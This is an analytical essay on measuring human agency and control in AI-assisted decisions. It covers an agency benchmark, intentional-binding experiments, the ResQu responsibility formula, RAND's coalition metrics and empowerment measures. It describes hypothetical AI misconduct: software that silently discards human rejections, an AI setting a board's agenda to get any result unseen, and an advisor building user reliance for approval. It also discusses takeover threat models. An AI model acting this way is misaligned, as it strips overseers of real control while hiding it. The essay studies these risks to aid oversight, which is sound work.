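A language model wrote the users' messages, and the researchers kept 500 for each behaviour, 3,000 in all. Another model, OpenAI's o3, scored each reply by starting from ten points and subtracting some for each fault on a list. In one test, a statistics student wanted help understanding a puzzling result without being told the answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked guiding questions and suggested an experiment, and scored ten. Claude 3 Haiku explained the answer directly and scored zero.

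Some of the behaviours require a model to go along with the user, and others require it to resist. In the tests for value manipulation, the user cares more about something odd, such as palindromes, than about a conventional benefit such as money, and the model should respect that. In the tests for important decisions, the user wants the model to make a major life choice for them, and it should leave the choice to them. A single total would hide the fact that Anthropic's models, which supported agency most overall, had the lowest score of any developer's for avoiding value manipulation, at 25.1%.

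A person who has thought about a choice and deliberately delegates it is exercising agency, so handing the decision back is not always the more supportive reply. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that people will disagree about such cases. When they had 468 online workers assess 900 replies, a typical worker's agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32 on Krippendorff's alpha, while o3's agreement with the average human score was 0.58. The researchers take this as support for using o3 as the judge, but the low agreement among workers also makes the human average a weak standard for checking any judge.

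The researchers describe the benchmark as a diagnostic tool and advise against treating it as an objective measure of agency or a score to maximise. The users are simulated and each test covers a single reply, so the scores can't show whether anyone gained or lost agency. The researchers suggest randomised trials in education, which could test, for example, whether students later solve more problems alone if their assistant asks guiding questions.

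### Feeling in control

Psychologists study the *sense of agency*, which is the feeling of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the world. The simplest way to measure it is a questionnaire, in which researchers ask people how much control they felt or, as in experiments with an information measure called ResQu, how responsible they felt for a decision. However, people may give the answer they think is expected.

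A less direct method uses *intentional binding*, the tendency to judge an action and its result as closer together in time when the action was voluntary. For example, if a tone follows a keypress, the delay tends to seem shorter to someone who chose to press the key than to someone whose finger a device pushed down. Researchers treat a shorter estimate of the delay as a sign of a stronger sense of agency, so participants only have to estimate time and don't have to think about control.

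Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used both methods in a simple flight simulator. Thirteen people with no particular flying expertise supervised an aircraft, and whenever another aircraft blocked its path, someone or something had to choose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and press a button to engage it. The experiment had four levels of automation:

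1. The participant did all three steps.
2. The computer chose the heading, and the participant set and engaged it.
3. The computer chose and set the heading, and the participant only pressed the button.
4. The computer did everything, and the participant watched.

After a delay of 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds, the screen showed whether the manoeuvre had worked. Participants estimated the delay each time, and after each block of trials they rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre. As automation increased, the estimates became longer and the ratings fell.

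The third level is the most relevant to human sign-off because the participant's only contribution was a button press, like the bank employee's click. At the first three levels, participants made the same final keypress and judged the same delay, but they felt less control when the computer had done more of the work beforehand. The fourth level is harder to compare with the others because it had no keypress, so participants judged the time between a green light and a sound instead. The drop in felt control did not appear at the shortest delay.

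A little help from a computer does not necessarily weaken the feeling of agency. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions*, a 2014 review, describes an experiment in which a computer helped people move a mouse pointer to a target. Binding persisted under mild assistance but declined when the assistance was stronger. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, a 2022 review, reports that people who acted on coercive orders felt less agency than people who chose freely, and that those who gave the orders felt less than when they acted themselves. If managers order employees to approve a machine's output, the organisation could therefore have nobody who feels in control of the result.

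### Does binding measure agency?

Berberian and colleagues argue that their results support binding as a measure of the sense of agency, because the estimates correlated strongly with the ratings (within-participant correlations averaged −0.84). But each correlation used only four points, one for each level of automation. Any two quantities that change steadily with automation would correlate strongly in this design, whether or not they measured the same thing.

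Critics think binding may come from perceiving a cause and its effect, even if the person doesn't feel like the cause. *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action* (Suzuki, Lush, Seth and Roseboom, 2019) tested this in virtual reality by comparing people's time estimates when they pressed a button with their estimates when they only watched a virtual hand press it. Binding was equally strong in both cases when the sights and sounds matched. This is a serious problem for using binding alone to measure agency.

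The autopilot results don't settle the dispute. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, a 2019 review, interprets them as showing that automation weakens both people's perception that their action caused an effect and their sense of responsibility for that effect. The critics could accept much of this interpretation. But the button caused the manoeuvre at all of the first three levels, so perceived causation alone doesn't obviously explain why the estimates differed. Attention might explain the difference, because a participant who has just worked out a heading and dialled it in may have less attention left for judging time than one who has been waiting to press a button.

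The dispute matters less than it may seem for an organisation that wants to show human control, because even a perfect measure of the sense of agency would measure a feeling. People can feel more in control when they actually have less control.

### When felt and actual control come apart

Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015), in *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, asked people to steer a moving dot into a square as quickly as possible with the left and right keys. In one condition the computer carried out every command. In another it ignored the wrong ones, so the dot reached the square more efficiently. Participants reported a stronger sense of agency with this assistance, even though the computer had ignored a large proportion of their commands.

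People may have mistaken the computer's skill for their own. In the master's thesis *Empirical Foundations for Meaningful Human Control*, Tiebosch (2024) doubts that this fully explains the results, because a later experiment found a similar effect when participants knew about the assistance. Tiebosch relates the results to tracking, which means a system's responsiveness to human reasons. The participants wanted the dot in the square, and ignoring a mistaken keypress served that aim better than following it. On this view, the sense of agency is evidence that a system tracks what people want.

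The argument works fairly well for the dot, because everyone agrees on the goal and the computer can detect wrong commands. It is weaker where the person may have a good reason that isn't available to the computer. It also doesn't easily explain the results of *Feedback of action outcome retrospectively influences sense of agency* (Oishi, Tanaka and Watanabe, 2018). Participants steered a dot to a target that switched unpredictably between white and blue, and they succeeded only if the target was white when the dot arrived. Success was therefore largely a matter of luck, and the system responded no better to people's reasons in successful trials, but people still reported more control over the dot after those trials.

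Questionnaires can help an organisation find employees who feel they have little control over decisions, which is worth knowing whatever the cause. But they are poor evidence that employees actually have control. Suppose a bank's employees can reject account freezes proposed by its software, but the software began discarding rejections it calculated to be mistaken and then showed employees how few errors their team had made. The employees might report feeling more in control than before, even though they could no longer stop a freeze that the software calculated to be correct.

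## An information measure of the human share in a decision

Researchers can also estimate a reviewer's contribution from the decisions, without asking how anyone felt. If the software's recommendations are enough to predict every decision, the reviewer has contributed nothing. Douer and Meyer (2018) turned this idea into a formula in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*.

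The model measures causal responsibility, a person's actual contribution to an outcome. Douer and Meyer distinguish this from role responsibility (the duties that come with a job) and moral responsibility (whether someone deserves blame or praise). The bank employee who must check every recommended freeze has role responsibility for the checks. If the employee simply copies the software's recommendations, their causal responsibility under the model is zero. Whether they deserve blame for a wrongful freeze also depends on what they knew and what else they could have done.

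### From uncertainty to a share

The formula uses *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. For a decision X that can take several values x, each with probability p(x), the entropy in bits is:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A decision that goes each way half the time has an entropy of 1 bit. One that goes the same way 95% of the time has about 0.29 bits, and one that never varies has 0 bits. *Conditional entropy*, H(X|Y), is the uncertainty that remains about X after learning Y.

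Let Y be the software's recommendation and X the employee's choice, each of which is either "freeze" or "leave open". The human share is then:

Resp(X) = H(X|Y) / H(X), where H(X|Y) = H(X,Y) − H(Y)

H(X,Y) is the joint entropy of the recommendation and the choice. The result ranges from 0, when the recommendation determines the choice, to 1, when the two are unrelated. In the general version of the model, Y also includes the data the machine collects and its analysis of them. The uncertainty about the outcome that remains once Y is known counts as the person's contribution.

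Suppose the software recommends a freeze in exactly half of all cases, so that H(Y) is 1. Four reviewers would score as follows:

| Reviewer | How often they differ from the software | H(X,Y) | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always agrees | 0% | 1 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 2 | 1 |
| Expert who judges each case independently | 2%, equally in both directions | 1.14 | 0.14 |
| Reverses 2% of recommendations at random | 2% | 1.14 | 0.14 |

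For the expert, the four possible pairs have probabilities of 0.49, 0.49, 0.01 and 0.01. Their entropy is 1.14 bits, and subtracting the 1 bit for Y leaves 0.14 bits. H(X) is also 1 bit, so the share is 0.14.

The coin gets the maximum score because the software's recommendation doesn't help predict how it lands. A high score therefore shows that a person's choices don't depend on the software's output, but not that the choices are good.

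The last two reviewers get the same score for very different work. The expert studies every file and would decide almost the same way without the software. The expert and the software agree in 98% of cases because both are usually right. The other reviewer copies the software and occasionally reverses it for no reason. The formula uses only the frequency of each pair of recommendation and choice, and these frequencies are identical for the two reviewers. If the software began to freeze accounts wrongly, the expert would reject many of the freezes while the other reviewer would still reject about 2%, so seeded errors would distinguish the two.

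For the expert, 0.14 is a fair measure only of how much of the outcome nobody could have predicted from the software alone. Work that both the person and the machine do counts towards the machine. *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (2024) proposes a ratio for text that counts this overlap as human. It divides the information that the human's input shares with the finished text by all the information in the text. If the expert's own judgement is the input and the final decision is the output, this ratio gives the expert 100% instead of 14%. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), which discusses how researchers should disclose their use of AI, warns that a percentage split between human and machine "lacks a stable interpretation unless the quantity being measured is specified".

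The human share can also contradict the override rate, a simpler measure. Someone who reverses every recommendation has an override rate of 100% but a human share of zero, because the software's output still predicts every choice.

The human share also depends heavily on which cases are included. Suppose the bank's software scans a million accounts and recommends freezing 10,000, and the employee rejects 300 of those freezes. The approval log contains only the 10,000, so Y never varies in it. Knowing Y therefore removes no uncertainty about the employee's choices, and the human share is 100%. It would be 100% even if the employee had rejected only one freeze. Adding the 990,000 accounts that the software did not flag, and that stayed open without any human decision, reduces the share to about 2.5%. A bank could publish either figure and describe its calculation truthfully.

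### A weapon whose operator decides everything

Douer and Meyer apply the model to a simplified weapon system. The machine classifies each object it detects as a target or as "noise", an object that resembles a target but should not be attacked. The operator sees this classification, has some separate information about the object, and always makes the final decision.

The machine and the operator each have a *sensitivity*, written d′, which measures how well they can tell targets from noise. It is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average reading for targets and the average reading for noise. An observer with a d′ of 0 cannot tell them apart. The model assumes that the operator is rational, knows how accurate the machine is, and weights its classification accordingly.

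In the main example, a fifth of the objects are targets. The human share drops below 20% once the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, and is very close to zero once it is more than three times as sensitive. If the machine is less than a third as sensitive, the human share is almost 100%. When the two are equally sensitive, the share is 40–60% if both are accurate and 60–80% if both are poor, because a poor machine gives the operator little useful information.

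The operator's authority is the same in all these cases. Douer and Meyer conclude that the human share is often low even when people have major functions, and that simplistic demands to keep a human in the loop "can be misleading and futile". They distinguish this problem from operators' lack of authority to do their job. Even an operator with full authority contributes little if the sensible choice is nearly always to follow the machine.

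A disagreement about values can raise the human share again. If the machine is three times as sensitive as the operator, and its designers and the operator weigh mistakes the same way, the share is under 10%. It rises to 40–50% if the operator's threshold for attacking is very different from the machine's, for example because the operator considers hitting a civilian far worse than the designers did. A rational operator then relies less on the machine's classification, even though the machine is better at recognising targets.

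The model gives the same score to an operator in the loop, who must authorise each attack, and one on the loop, who must abort an attack to stop it. In both designs the operator receives the same information and makes the final decision. But the model leaves out time, and an operator who responds too slowly prevents the attack in the first design and allows it in the second. This is a good reason to treat the two roles as different in kind, as Baum and Laux do.

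The analysis also shows that the human share would make a bad target, because the easiest way to raise it is to give the operator a worse machine. Douer and Meyer say that regulators and designers will have to choose between more autonomous systems and deliberately limited ones. They worry that if the compromise is to keep a human in the loop while machines become ever more capable, people will be there just to satisfy the rules.

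### Testing the model with students

The weapon analysis is a calculation about an ideal operator. To find out whether real people behave similarly, Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, ran two laboratory experiments. (The preprint misprints the formula, with H(X) in place of H(Y) as the term to subtract. On the bank's approval log, this would turn a share of 100% into zero.)

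In the first experiment, sixty students at Tel Aviv University played quality inspectors in a factory. Each item appeared as a rectangle, and defective items tended to be longer. A red or green light showed whether an automatic classifier had classified the item as defective or good, and the student then accepted or rejected it. Students gained a point for a correct answer, lost one for rejecting a good item and lost two for accepting a defective one.

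Half the students saw good and defective items whose lengths overlapped heavily, which made these students weak inspectors (d′ = 1). The other half saw items whose lengths were easier to tell apart (d′ = 2.3). Every student worked through 100 items with a weak classifier (69% accurate) and 100 with a strong one (87% accurate). The first 50 items with each classifier were mainly for practice.

The second experiment involved 30 other students, all weak inspectors with strong classifiers. One classifier had a threshold that suited the students' payoffs. The other's threshold was far more cautious, so it flagged nearly every defective item but also 65% of the good ones.

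| Experiment | Student | Classifier | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| 1 | Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% |
| 1 | Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| 1 | Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% |
| 2 | Weak | Strong, suitable threshold | 12% | 43% |
| 2 | Weak | Strong, overcautious | 73% | 85% |

The students also rated their own contribution by answering three questions on a scale from 1 to 7. Across the six conditions, the measured share had a correlation of 0.98 with the predicted share and 0.94 with these ratings.

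These correlations are weaker evidence than they look because each uses only six averages. A correlation also measures whether two quantities rise and fall together, not whether they are equal, so this one could reach 0.98 even though one prediction was 34 percentage points too low. Two of the three questions about the felt share asked how much students had used or relied on the classifier, so some relation between their answers and their behaviour is unsurprising. Even so, a further analysis found that the ratings depended more on how good the classifier seemed than on what the students had actually contributed.

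The predictions were furthest off for weak inspectors using the strong classifier. They should have followed it nearly always, but they overestimated their own ability and kept overruling it. Their human share was 46%, almost four times the predicted level, and the extra involvement made the decisions worse. In the first experiment, their combined sensitivity with the classifier was 2.0, compared with 2.3 for the classifier alone, so they would have done better to follow it every time. An organisation that saw only the 46% might take it as a sign of healthy oversight.

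Most of the students were engineering undergraduates, and they learned at once whether each answer was right. Few people who review AI recommendations at work get feedback that quickly, if at all, so they may find it even harder to learn when to trust the machine.

### From the laboratory to real records

To use the formula outside a laboratory, an analyst has to know the probabilities or estimate them from a long record. The probabilities must also be stationary (constant over time), and the record must be representative of the system's general behavior. These conditions are hard to meet in a bank, where vendors update the software, fraudsters change their methods and employees get tired.

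Suppose an employee copies the software's recommendations for six months. A faulty update then makes the recommendations random, and the employee ignores them for the next six months. If freezes make up half of the recommendations and half of the decisions throughout, the human share is 0 in the first period and 1 in the second. Pooling the data gives 0.81, which matches neither period nor their average of 0.5. Douer and Meyer advise analysts to limit the calculation to stable periods or repeat it over time, and to check how much the result changes when the inputs change.

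In *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019) tried the model at an Israeli cheese factory. When a sensor indicates that a milk tank is empty, the control-room operator presses a button that flushes the tank with detergent. If the sensor is wrong, the detergent ruins the milk, but only about one alert in 4,000 is false. An operator who suspects a false alert can walk over and look into the tank, which delays production by 15 minutes and costs about 750 shekels. A ruined tank costs 5,040 shekels on average.

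The operators estimated that they could tell from memory, with 90% accuracy, whether a tank was empty. Even when an operator believes that the tank still contains milk, the alert has a 99.8% chance of being right. The expected loss from flushing is then about 11 shekels, compared with about 748 from going to check. The best policy is to follow every alert, so the operator's share is zero.

Douer and colleagues then described three incidents to five of the factory's employees. In one, an operator obeyed a false alert and ruined 2,000 litres of milk in a tank that the shift supervisor had filled half an hour earlier. The operator among the five thought the person in the story bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor among them assigned full responsibility, and the finance chief, the quality manager and a production worker gave similar ratings. The researchers call these answers anecdotal,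 but warn that managers may blame operators for following an alarm they were right to trust.

The warning is fair, but so is the managers' complaint about this incident. A full tank normally lasts about four hours, so an alert half an hour after a refill is much more suspicious than the average alert. The shift supervisor knew about the refill, and the operator could have called to ask. The human share of zero is an average over all alerts, so it doesn't show whether the operator could have prevented this loss.

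### Judging a single decision

Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, acknowledge that nobody can calculate the average share from a single event. They add two measures for investigating one past decision. The first estimates how much of the information behind the decision came from the person:

D(a,s) / [D(a,s) + D(a,h)]

Here *a* is the best estimate of the situation using all available information, *s* is the estimate from the system's information alone, and *h* is the estimate from the person's information alone. D is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If *a* and *s* are identical, the person's information changed nothing and the score is zero.

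The second measure rates how reasonable the person's action was. It compares the action's expected value with that of the best option, given what the person knew at the time. The best option scores 1, and worse options score closer to 0.

In their example, a system raises an alert that on its own implies a 72% chance of a real problem. The person's own observation implies a 1% chance, and the two together imply 8%. The distances are 0.58 and 0.16, so the person supplied 79% of the information. The person ignores the alert and the problem turns out to be real, but the choice still scores 1 for reasonableness because it was the best one at the time. Scoring the choice this way is clearly better than judging people by results alone.

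However, the reasonableness score depends on the unit of value, because it is the exponential of a difference in expected value. In one of Douer and Meyer's cases, the two options are so close that the worse one scores 78%. If an analyst used a unit one tenth as large, every value would be ten times higher and the same action would score about 9%. A court would need an agreed way to choose the unit before it could use such a number. The information measure is also harder to apply than it looks, because it describes someone who combines the evidence perfectly, while investigators usually see only what the person did.

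### The supervisor who rarely needs to act

Douer and Meyer also propose the average share as a measure of how meaningful a person's involvement is. They assume that meaningful human control requires a person to have some causal responsibility for the outcome.

Suppose the bank's freezes take effect automatically unless a supervisor stops them. The supervisor reads every file, understands the software and has full authority to intervene. If the software makes no mistakes for a year, the supervisor stops nothing and scores zero, the same score an absent supervisor would get.

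According to Baum and Laux, if a decision goes ahead without anyone's approval, a supervisor who watches it and chooses not to intervene makes no causal difference to that decision. They argue that the watching still matters, because the supervisor would have prevented a defective decision. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, likewise require an effective overseer to have causal power, which they define as the ability to make a relevant difference. The overseer doesn't have to use it often. The overseer must also know enough about the situation, be in control of their own actions and have intentions that fit the role. The attentive supervisor could meet all four conditions in a year without intervening. Like tracking, these conditions partly concern what would happen if the facts were different.

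Douer and Meyer reply that their measure is causal, not moral, and that it averages over all situations, including those in which the machine errs. A low score therefore doesn't mean that the supervisor was negligent or would have contributed nothing in an emergency. If the software makes a mistake in one case in 1,000 and the supervisor always stops it, those interventions count toward the score.

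They add very little to the share, though. With recommendations evenly split between freezing and leaving open, this supervisor's share would be about 0.01. Entropy depends on how often something happens, not on what is at stake, so stopping a freeze that would have bankrupted a family business adds no more than stopping a trivial one. The reply is a good defence against the charge that using the model means blaming or belittling the supervisor. It doesn't justify using the share as a measure of meaningful control, because an excellent supervisor can have a very low score.

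The premise is plausible if "causal responsibility" means that the outcome depended on the person. Chockler and Halpern define a measure of this kind in *Responsibility and Blame*. A person's degree of responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that person. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the result is 6 to 5, every vote for the winner is decisive, so each of those voters has a degree of 1.

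By Chockler and Halpern's measure, an employee whose approval is necessary for a freeze has a degree of responsibility of 1 for every freeze they approve, even if they never open a file. The ResQu model would give an employee who approves everything a share of zero. It is therefore better at detecting automatic approval, while Chockler and Halpern's measure better reflects the employee's power to refuse. Neither measure is enough to identify a competent supervisor. Chockler and Halpern say that their definition leaves out intentions and possible alternative actions, both of which matter for moral judgement.

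There are other ways to define a causal share. *On Quantitative Analysis of Responsibility in Multiagent Systems* (Mu and Oren, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of causal responsibility. Someone has the first kind if they could have prevented an outcome that the others had no way to prevent, the second if they could have prevented it given what the others actually did, and the third if they were a necessary member of the group that produced it. The paper proposes three measures of each kind, one based on entropy, and finds that the measures give very different results. An organisation that reports a human share should therefore also state the formula it used.

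The ResQu model also counts some of the most effective human control as the machine's. If a manager forbids the software to freeze any account that receives a salary, that rule shapes thousands of recommendations. All of its influence is part of Y, so the manager's share is zero. Baum and Laux call this anticipatory control and expect it to remain workable for AI agents that act too quickly for anyone to correct them in real time. To measure the manager's influence, an analyst would have to compare the software's decisions with and without the rule. The supervisor's power to stop a freeze needs a similar test, such as planting a wrongful freeze, because the records of an uneventful year contain no evidence of that power.

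## Measures of how much power people keep

The ResQu model gives a score of zero to a supervisor who watches faultless software for a year, even though the supervisor could have stopped every account freeze. Measures of power instead assess what people could bring about if they tried. Researchers designed some of them for whole groups and for long periods, during which an organisation may hand over many small decisions without anyone noticing how many.

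RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, published a model for groups in April 2026. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, draw on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions. A *decisive coalition* is a set of members who can settle a choice if they agree, whatever everyone else wants. It is *minimal* if it would stop being decisive after losing any one member. Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics:

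- the distribution of decisive coalitions, or roughly which groups can settle which choices
- the size of minimal coalitions
- the composition of minimal coalitions, including how many of their members are human

Suppose the bank's board has five members and decides by majority. Any three members can win a vote, so there are ten minimal coalitions. The bank then replaces the human members with AI systems, one at a time.

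| AI members | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions | Minimal size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 3 |

The minimal size of a majority stays at three even when no humans are left, so size alone can't measure how much power people keep. The composition of the majorities does show the change. The first AI member takes a fifth of the seats but removes six of the ten all-human majorities. With two AI members, the humans can still decide alone if all three agree. With three, only the AI members can decide alone.

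These counts treat the members as independent. If two AI members run on the same model and always vote alike, they need only one human ally to win, while the humans must all agree to defeat them. The Shapley–Shubik index, an older measure from game theory that *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (2026) reviews, accounts for this. It defines a member's power as the share of all possible orders of joining a coalition in which that member's arrival turns a losing coalition into a winning one. Two AI members have 20% of the voting power each, or 40% together, if they vote independently, and 50% if they vote as a bloc.

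### When an AI sets the agenda

Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways in which people can lose collective agency. In *human disenfranchisement*, fewer people have a role in decisions. If the bank cuts an all-human board from five members to three, the minimal size falls from three to two, and in this case size is the informative metric. In *AI enfranchisement*, AI systems gain decision-making power, as in the table. In *AI agenda control*, AI systems shape which options reach the people who decide.

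Suppose all five board members are human and they have three ways to deal with a suspicious account: freeze it, hold large transfers for a day, or phone the customer. Two members prefer them in that order. Two prefer hold, then phone, then freeze. The fifth prefers phone, then freeze, then hold. When the board votes on two options at a time, freeze beats hold 3 to 2, hold beats phone 4 to 1, and phone beats freeze 3 to 2.

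An AI system prepares the board's papers and puts only two of the three options on the ballot. If it leaves out "phone", the board votes to freeze. If it leaves out "freeze", the board votes to hold. If it leaves out "hold", the board votes to phone. The AI can therefore get any of the three results without casting a vote.

If an analyst applied RAND's metrics only to the vote, none of them would show the problem, because the board still has ten all-human coalitions of three. The analyst could instead treat drafting the ballot as part of the decision. An option would then need three human votes and the AI's agreement to list it, so every minimal coalition would have four members, one of them an AI. This change in composition would show the problem. Coalition size would also change, but the increase from three to four could be mistaken for wider participation. The distribution of decisive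 coalitions would change too, since no group of humans could choose the option missing from the ballot.

All of this depends on knowing what the AI left out. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control "practically invisible" because people never learn about the excluded options. The bank could log every option the software considered, but that would miss any option the software never generated. A better check would be for board members to list their own options before they see the AI's.

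### The point of no return

The model has a terminal state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Moon and Boudreaux propose that organisations monitor for this state to see how close they are to losing human agency irreversibly.

This description is incomplete without the composition metric. A twelve-person jury that must be unanimous also has only one minimal coalition, all twelve jurors, but AI has not disempowered it. The number of coalitions also doesn't explain why a loss of power would be permanent. Boudreaux gives practical reasons for that: AI systems in control might not give power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from many institutions at once would be costly and complex.

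Moon and Boudreaux therefore recommend testing separately whether an organisation could restore human decision-making. The bank could switch off its fraud software for a day and see whether its employees can still find fraud. This seems the most useful of the recommendations because it produces evidence about people's abilities without requiring a model of the whole organisation.

They also suggest that policymakers consider minimum requirements for human presence in decisive coalitions, in areas such as democratic government, military applications and critical infrastructure. The effect of such a rule would depend heavily on its wording. Suppose the bank's board has three humans and two AI members and needs four votes to act. Each minimal coalition then contains at least two humans, so the board would satisfy a rule that requires human presence, but the humans couldn't adopt anything without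 an AI member's vote. A stronger rule would require at least one decisive coalition made up entirely of humans.

Some risk models reduce human agency to a single number. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, use a score from 0, for no meaningful agency, to 1, for strong and effective human influence. They say that a higher score means more influence but that the scale is not calibrated. Two analysts could therefore give the same country 0.3 and 0.7, and no observation would settle which was right. The score also doesn't show how influence is spread among people or which decisions they can still contest.

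The score is still useful for distinguishing a temporary loss of influence from a permanent one. Sienicki and Sienicki use a separate symbol for the probability of avoiding a permanent loss of agency. People may have little influence at one moment but a good chance of regaining it, so a low score is not evidence that the loss is permanent.

### Counting what a person can bring about

Coalition metrics describe who can win a vote. Another family of measures looks at how much difference one person's actions can make to the world. The best known is *empowerment*, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It is the channel capacity from a person's actions to later states, meaning the most information that the person's choice of action could carry about what happens next:

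𝔈 = max I(A; S′), where I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′|A)

A is the action, S′ is the later state, and H is entropy, the measure of uncertainty also used in the ResQu model. The maximum covers every way of choosing among the available actions, so the result depends on what the person could do, not on what they usually do. An employee whose "approve" and "reject" buttons both work has 1 bit of empowerment for each freeze, even if they have never rejected one.

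An attentive supervisor who leaves their power unused therefore gets the same empowerment score as a colleague who never opens a file, since both have working buttons.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that empowerment has no clear connection to people's ability to attain goals. Their own metric starts from a list of goals a person might have, each of which is a set of states the person would like the world to be in. For each goal g, they estimate C(g), the probability that the person would attain it if they pursued it, with a discount for delay. The person's power, in bits, is:

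I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

The exponent ζ is greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. Someone who can attain any of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits of power, so two such goals give 1 bit and eight give 3 bits. The metric in effect counts attainable goals, giving less weight to unreliable ones.

The following table shows both measures for the bank, with ζ = 2 and no discount for delay. In the first four rows, the employee's possible goals are that the account ends up frozen and that it stays open.

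| Situation | Empowerment | Heitzig and Potham's power |
|---|---|---|
| Both buttons work and the employee makes no slips | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| The software ignores half of all rejections, at random | 0.32 bits | 0.32 bits |
| Both buttons work, but the employee presses the wrong one 10% of the time | 1 bit | 0.70 bits |
| The software freezes the account whatever the employee presses | 0 bits | 0 bits |
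| The employee picks one of two coin tosses, each with its own two outcomes | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The measures differ in the third row because Heitzig and Potham's includes a model of human behaviour, including mistakes, while empowerment depends only on what the buttons do. They also differ for the coin tosses. Empowerment is 1 bit, because the employee's choice of coin carries 1 bit of information about the result. Heitzig and Potham's measure gives zero bits, because even with the right coin the employee has only a one-half probability of getting any particular one of the four outcomes, and 4 × (½)² = 1. Zero is the more sensible answer for a person who wants a particular result.

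To combine several people's power, Heitzig and Potham use a formula that gives most weight to those who have least:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

The sum runs over all the people, and ξ sets the strength of the aversion to inequality. If Ana and Ben have 1 bit each and ξ is 1, their combined score is 0. If Ana then loses her only choice and falls to 0 bits, the combined score becomes negative, and no increase in Ben's power can bring it back to 0.

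This protection is weaker in a larger group, and whoever sets ξ decides how far gains in choice for some people can offset losses for others. With ξ = 1, large enough gains for two other people can offset Ana's loss. Heitzig and Potham prove that gains for k others can never do so if k is at most 2^ξ − 1, so protecting Ana's last choice against gains by a million people would take a ξ of about 20.

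### Comparing the measures

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, published in August, studies an AI that can only give advice. The paper sets four requirements for a measure of power in this setting:

1. It does not depend on an assumed probability distribution over goals.
2. It measures the ability to steer outcomes and not the good luck of being somewhere pleasant.
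3. It gives the advisor zero power if the advice has no effect, and the power of a direct agent if the person always obeys.
4. It allows subtraction, so that an analyst can state a loss of power as one number.

| Measure | What it measures | Oberman's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| POWER, by Turner and colleagues (2021) | The average value a person could obtain, over an assumed distribution of goals | Fails requirements 1 and 2 |
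| Empowerment | The information that actions can carry about later states | Meets 1 and 2 but fails 4 |
| Dominance order | Whether one situation is at least as good as another for every possible goal | Meets those it can express, but can't rank many pairs of situations |
| Heitzig and Potham's metrics | The number of goals a person can attain | The closest to Oberman's own measure |

POWER fails the second requirement because it is high wherever rewards arrive regardless of what anyone does. Empowerment fails the fourth because a loss of half a bit, for example, doesn't show which of the things they value a person can no longer attain. The dominance order can't compare a rich person confined to the house with a poor person who can travel.

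The comparison isn't neutral, because Oberman wrote the requirements and the definitions were designed to meet them. It also doesn't grade Heitzig and Potham's metrics on each requirement. Those metrics avoid an explicit distribution over goals, but the choice of which goals to list has a similar effect. For example, if an analyst splits "the account stays open" into "open with a warning" and "open without one", and the employee can choose between them, the employee's power rises from 1 bit to 1.58 bits even though nothing at the bank has changed.

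Oberman defines a person's power as the value they can guarantee whatever the advisor says, calculated for each possible set of preferences. The definition uses an influence share ε, the fraction of the person's behaviour that follows the advice. In the simplest example, the person can do a task worth 1 in every round, and a hostile advisor would steer them towards something worth 0. The person can then guarantee a value of 1 − ε per round, which is 0.7 when ε = 0.3.

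If the advisor is friendly and recommends only what the person would have done anyway, the results stay at 1 but the guarantee is still 0.7, so the person has lost control. No one could detect this from a record of good decisions, but it would matter a lot if a software update changed the advice.

A measure of what people can guarantee also reflects who controls the agenda. Three board members who agree can secure any of the three options if every option is on the ballot. If an AI system can remove an option after learning which one they want, they can't be sure of securing any of them. Oberman also treats control of the agenda as a reduction in what people can guarantee.

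The influence share can grow through use:

ε(next round) = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here η is how strongly a message builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. With η = 0.1 and no fading, ε goes from 0 to 0.10 and then to 0.19, so a measurement taken when the bank installs the software may soon be out of date. In one of Oberman's examples, an advisor that maximises users' approval has no incentive to build reliance in sessions of 15 rounds but gains from doing so in sessions of 16. The numbers come from a toy model, but the example shows that the length of the relationship can matter as much as the quality of any single answer.

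### If an AI maximised human power

Heitzig and Potham designed their metric as an objective for AI systems. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), they tested an earlier version in a small simulated grid. A locked door blocked a simulated human's way, and the robot didn't know where the human wanted to go. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step aside.

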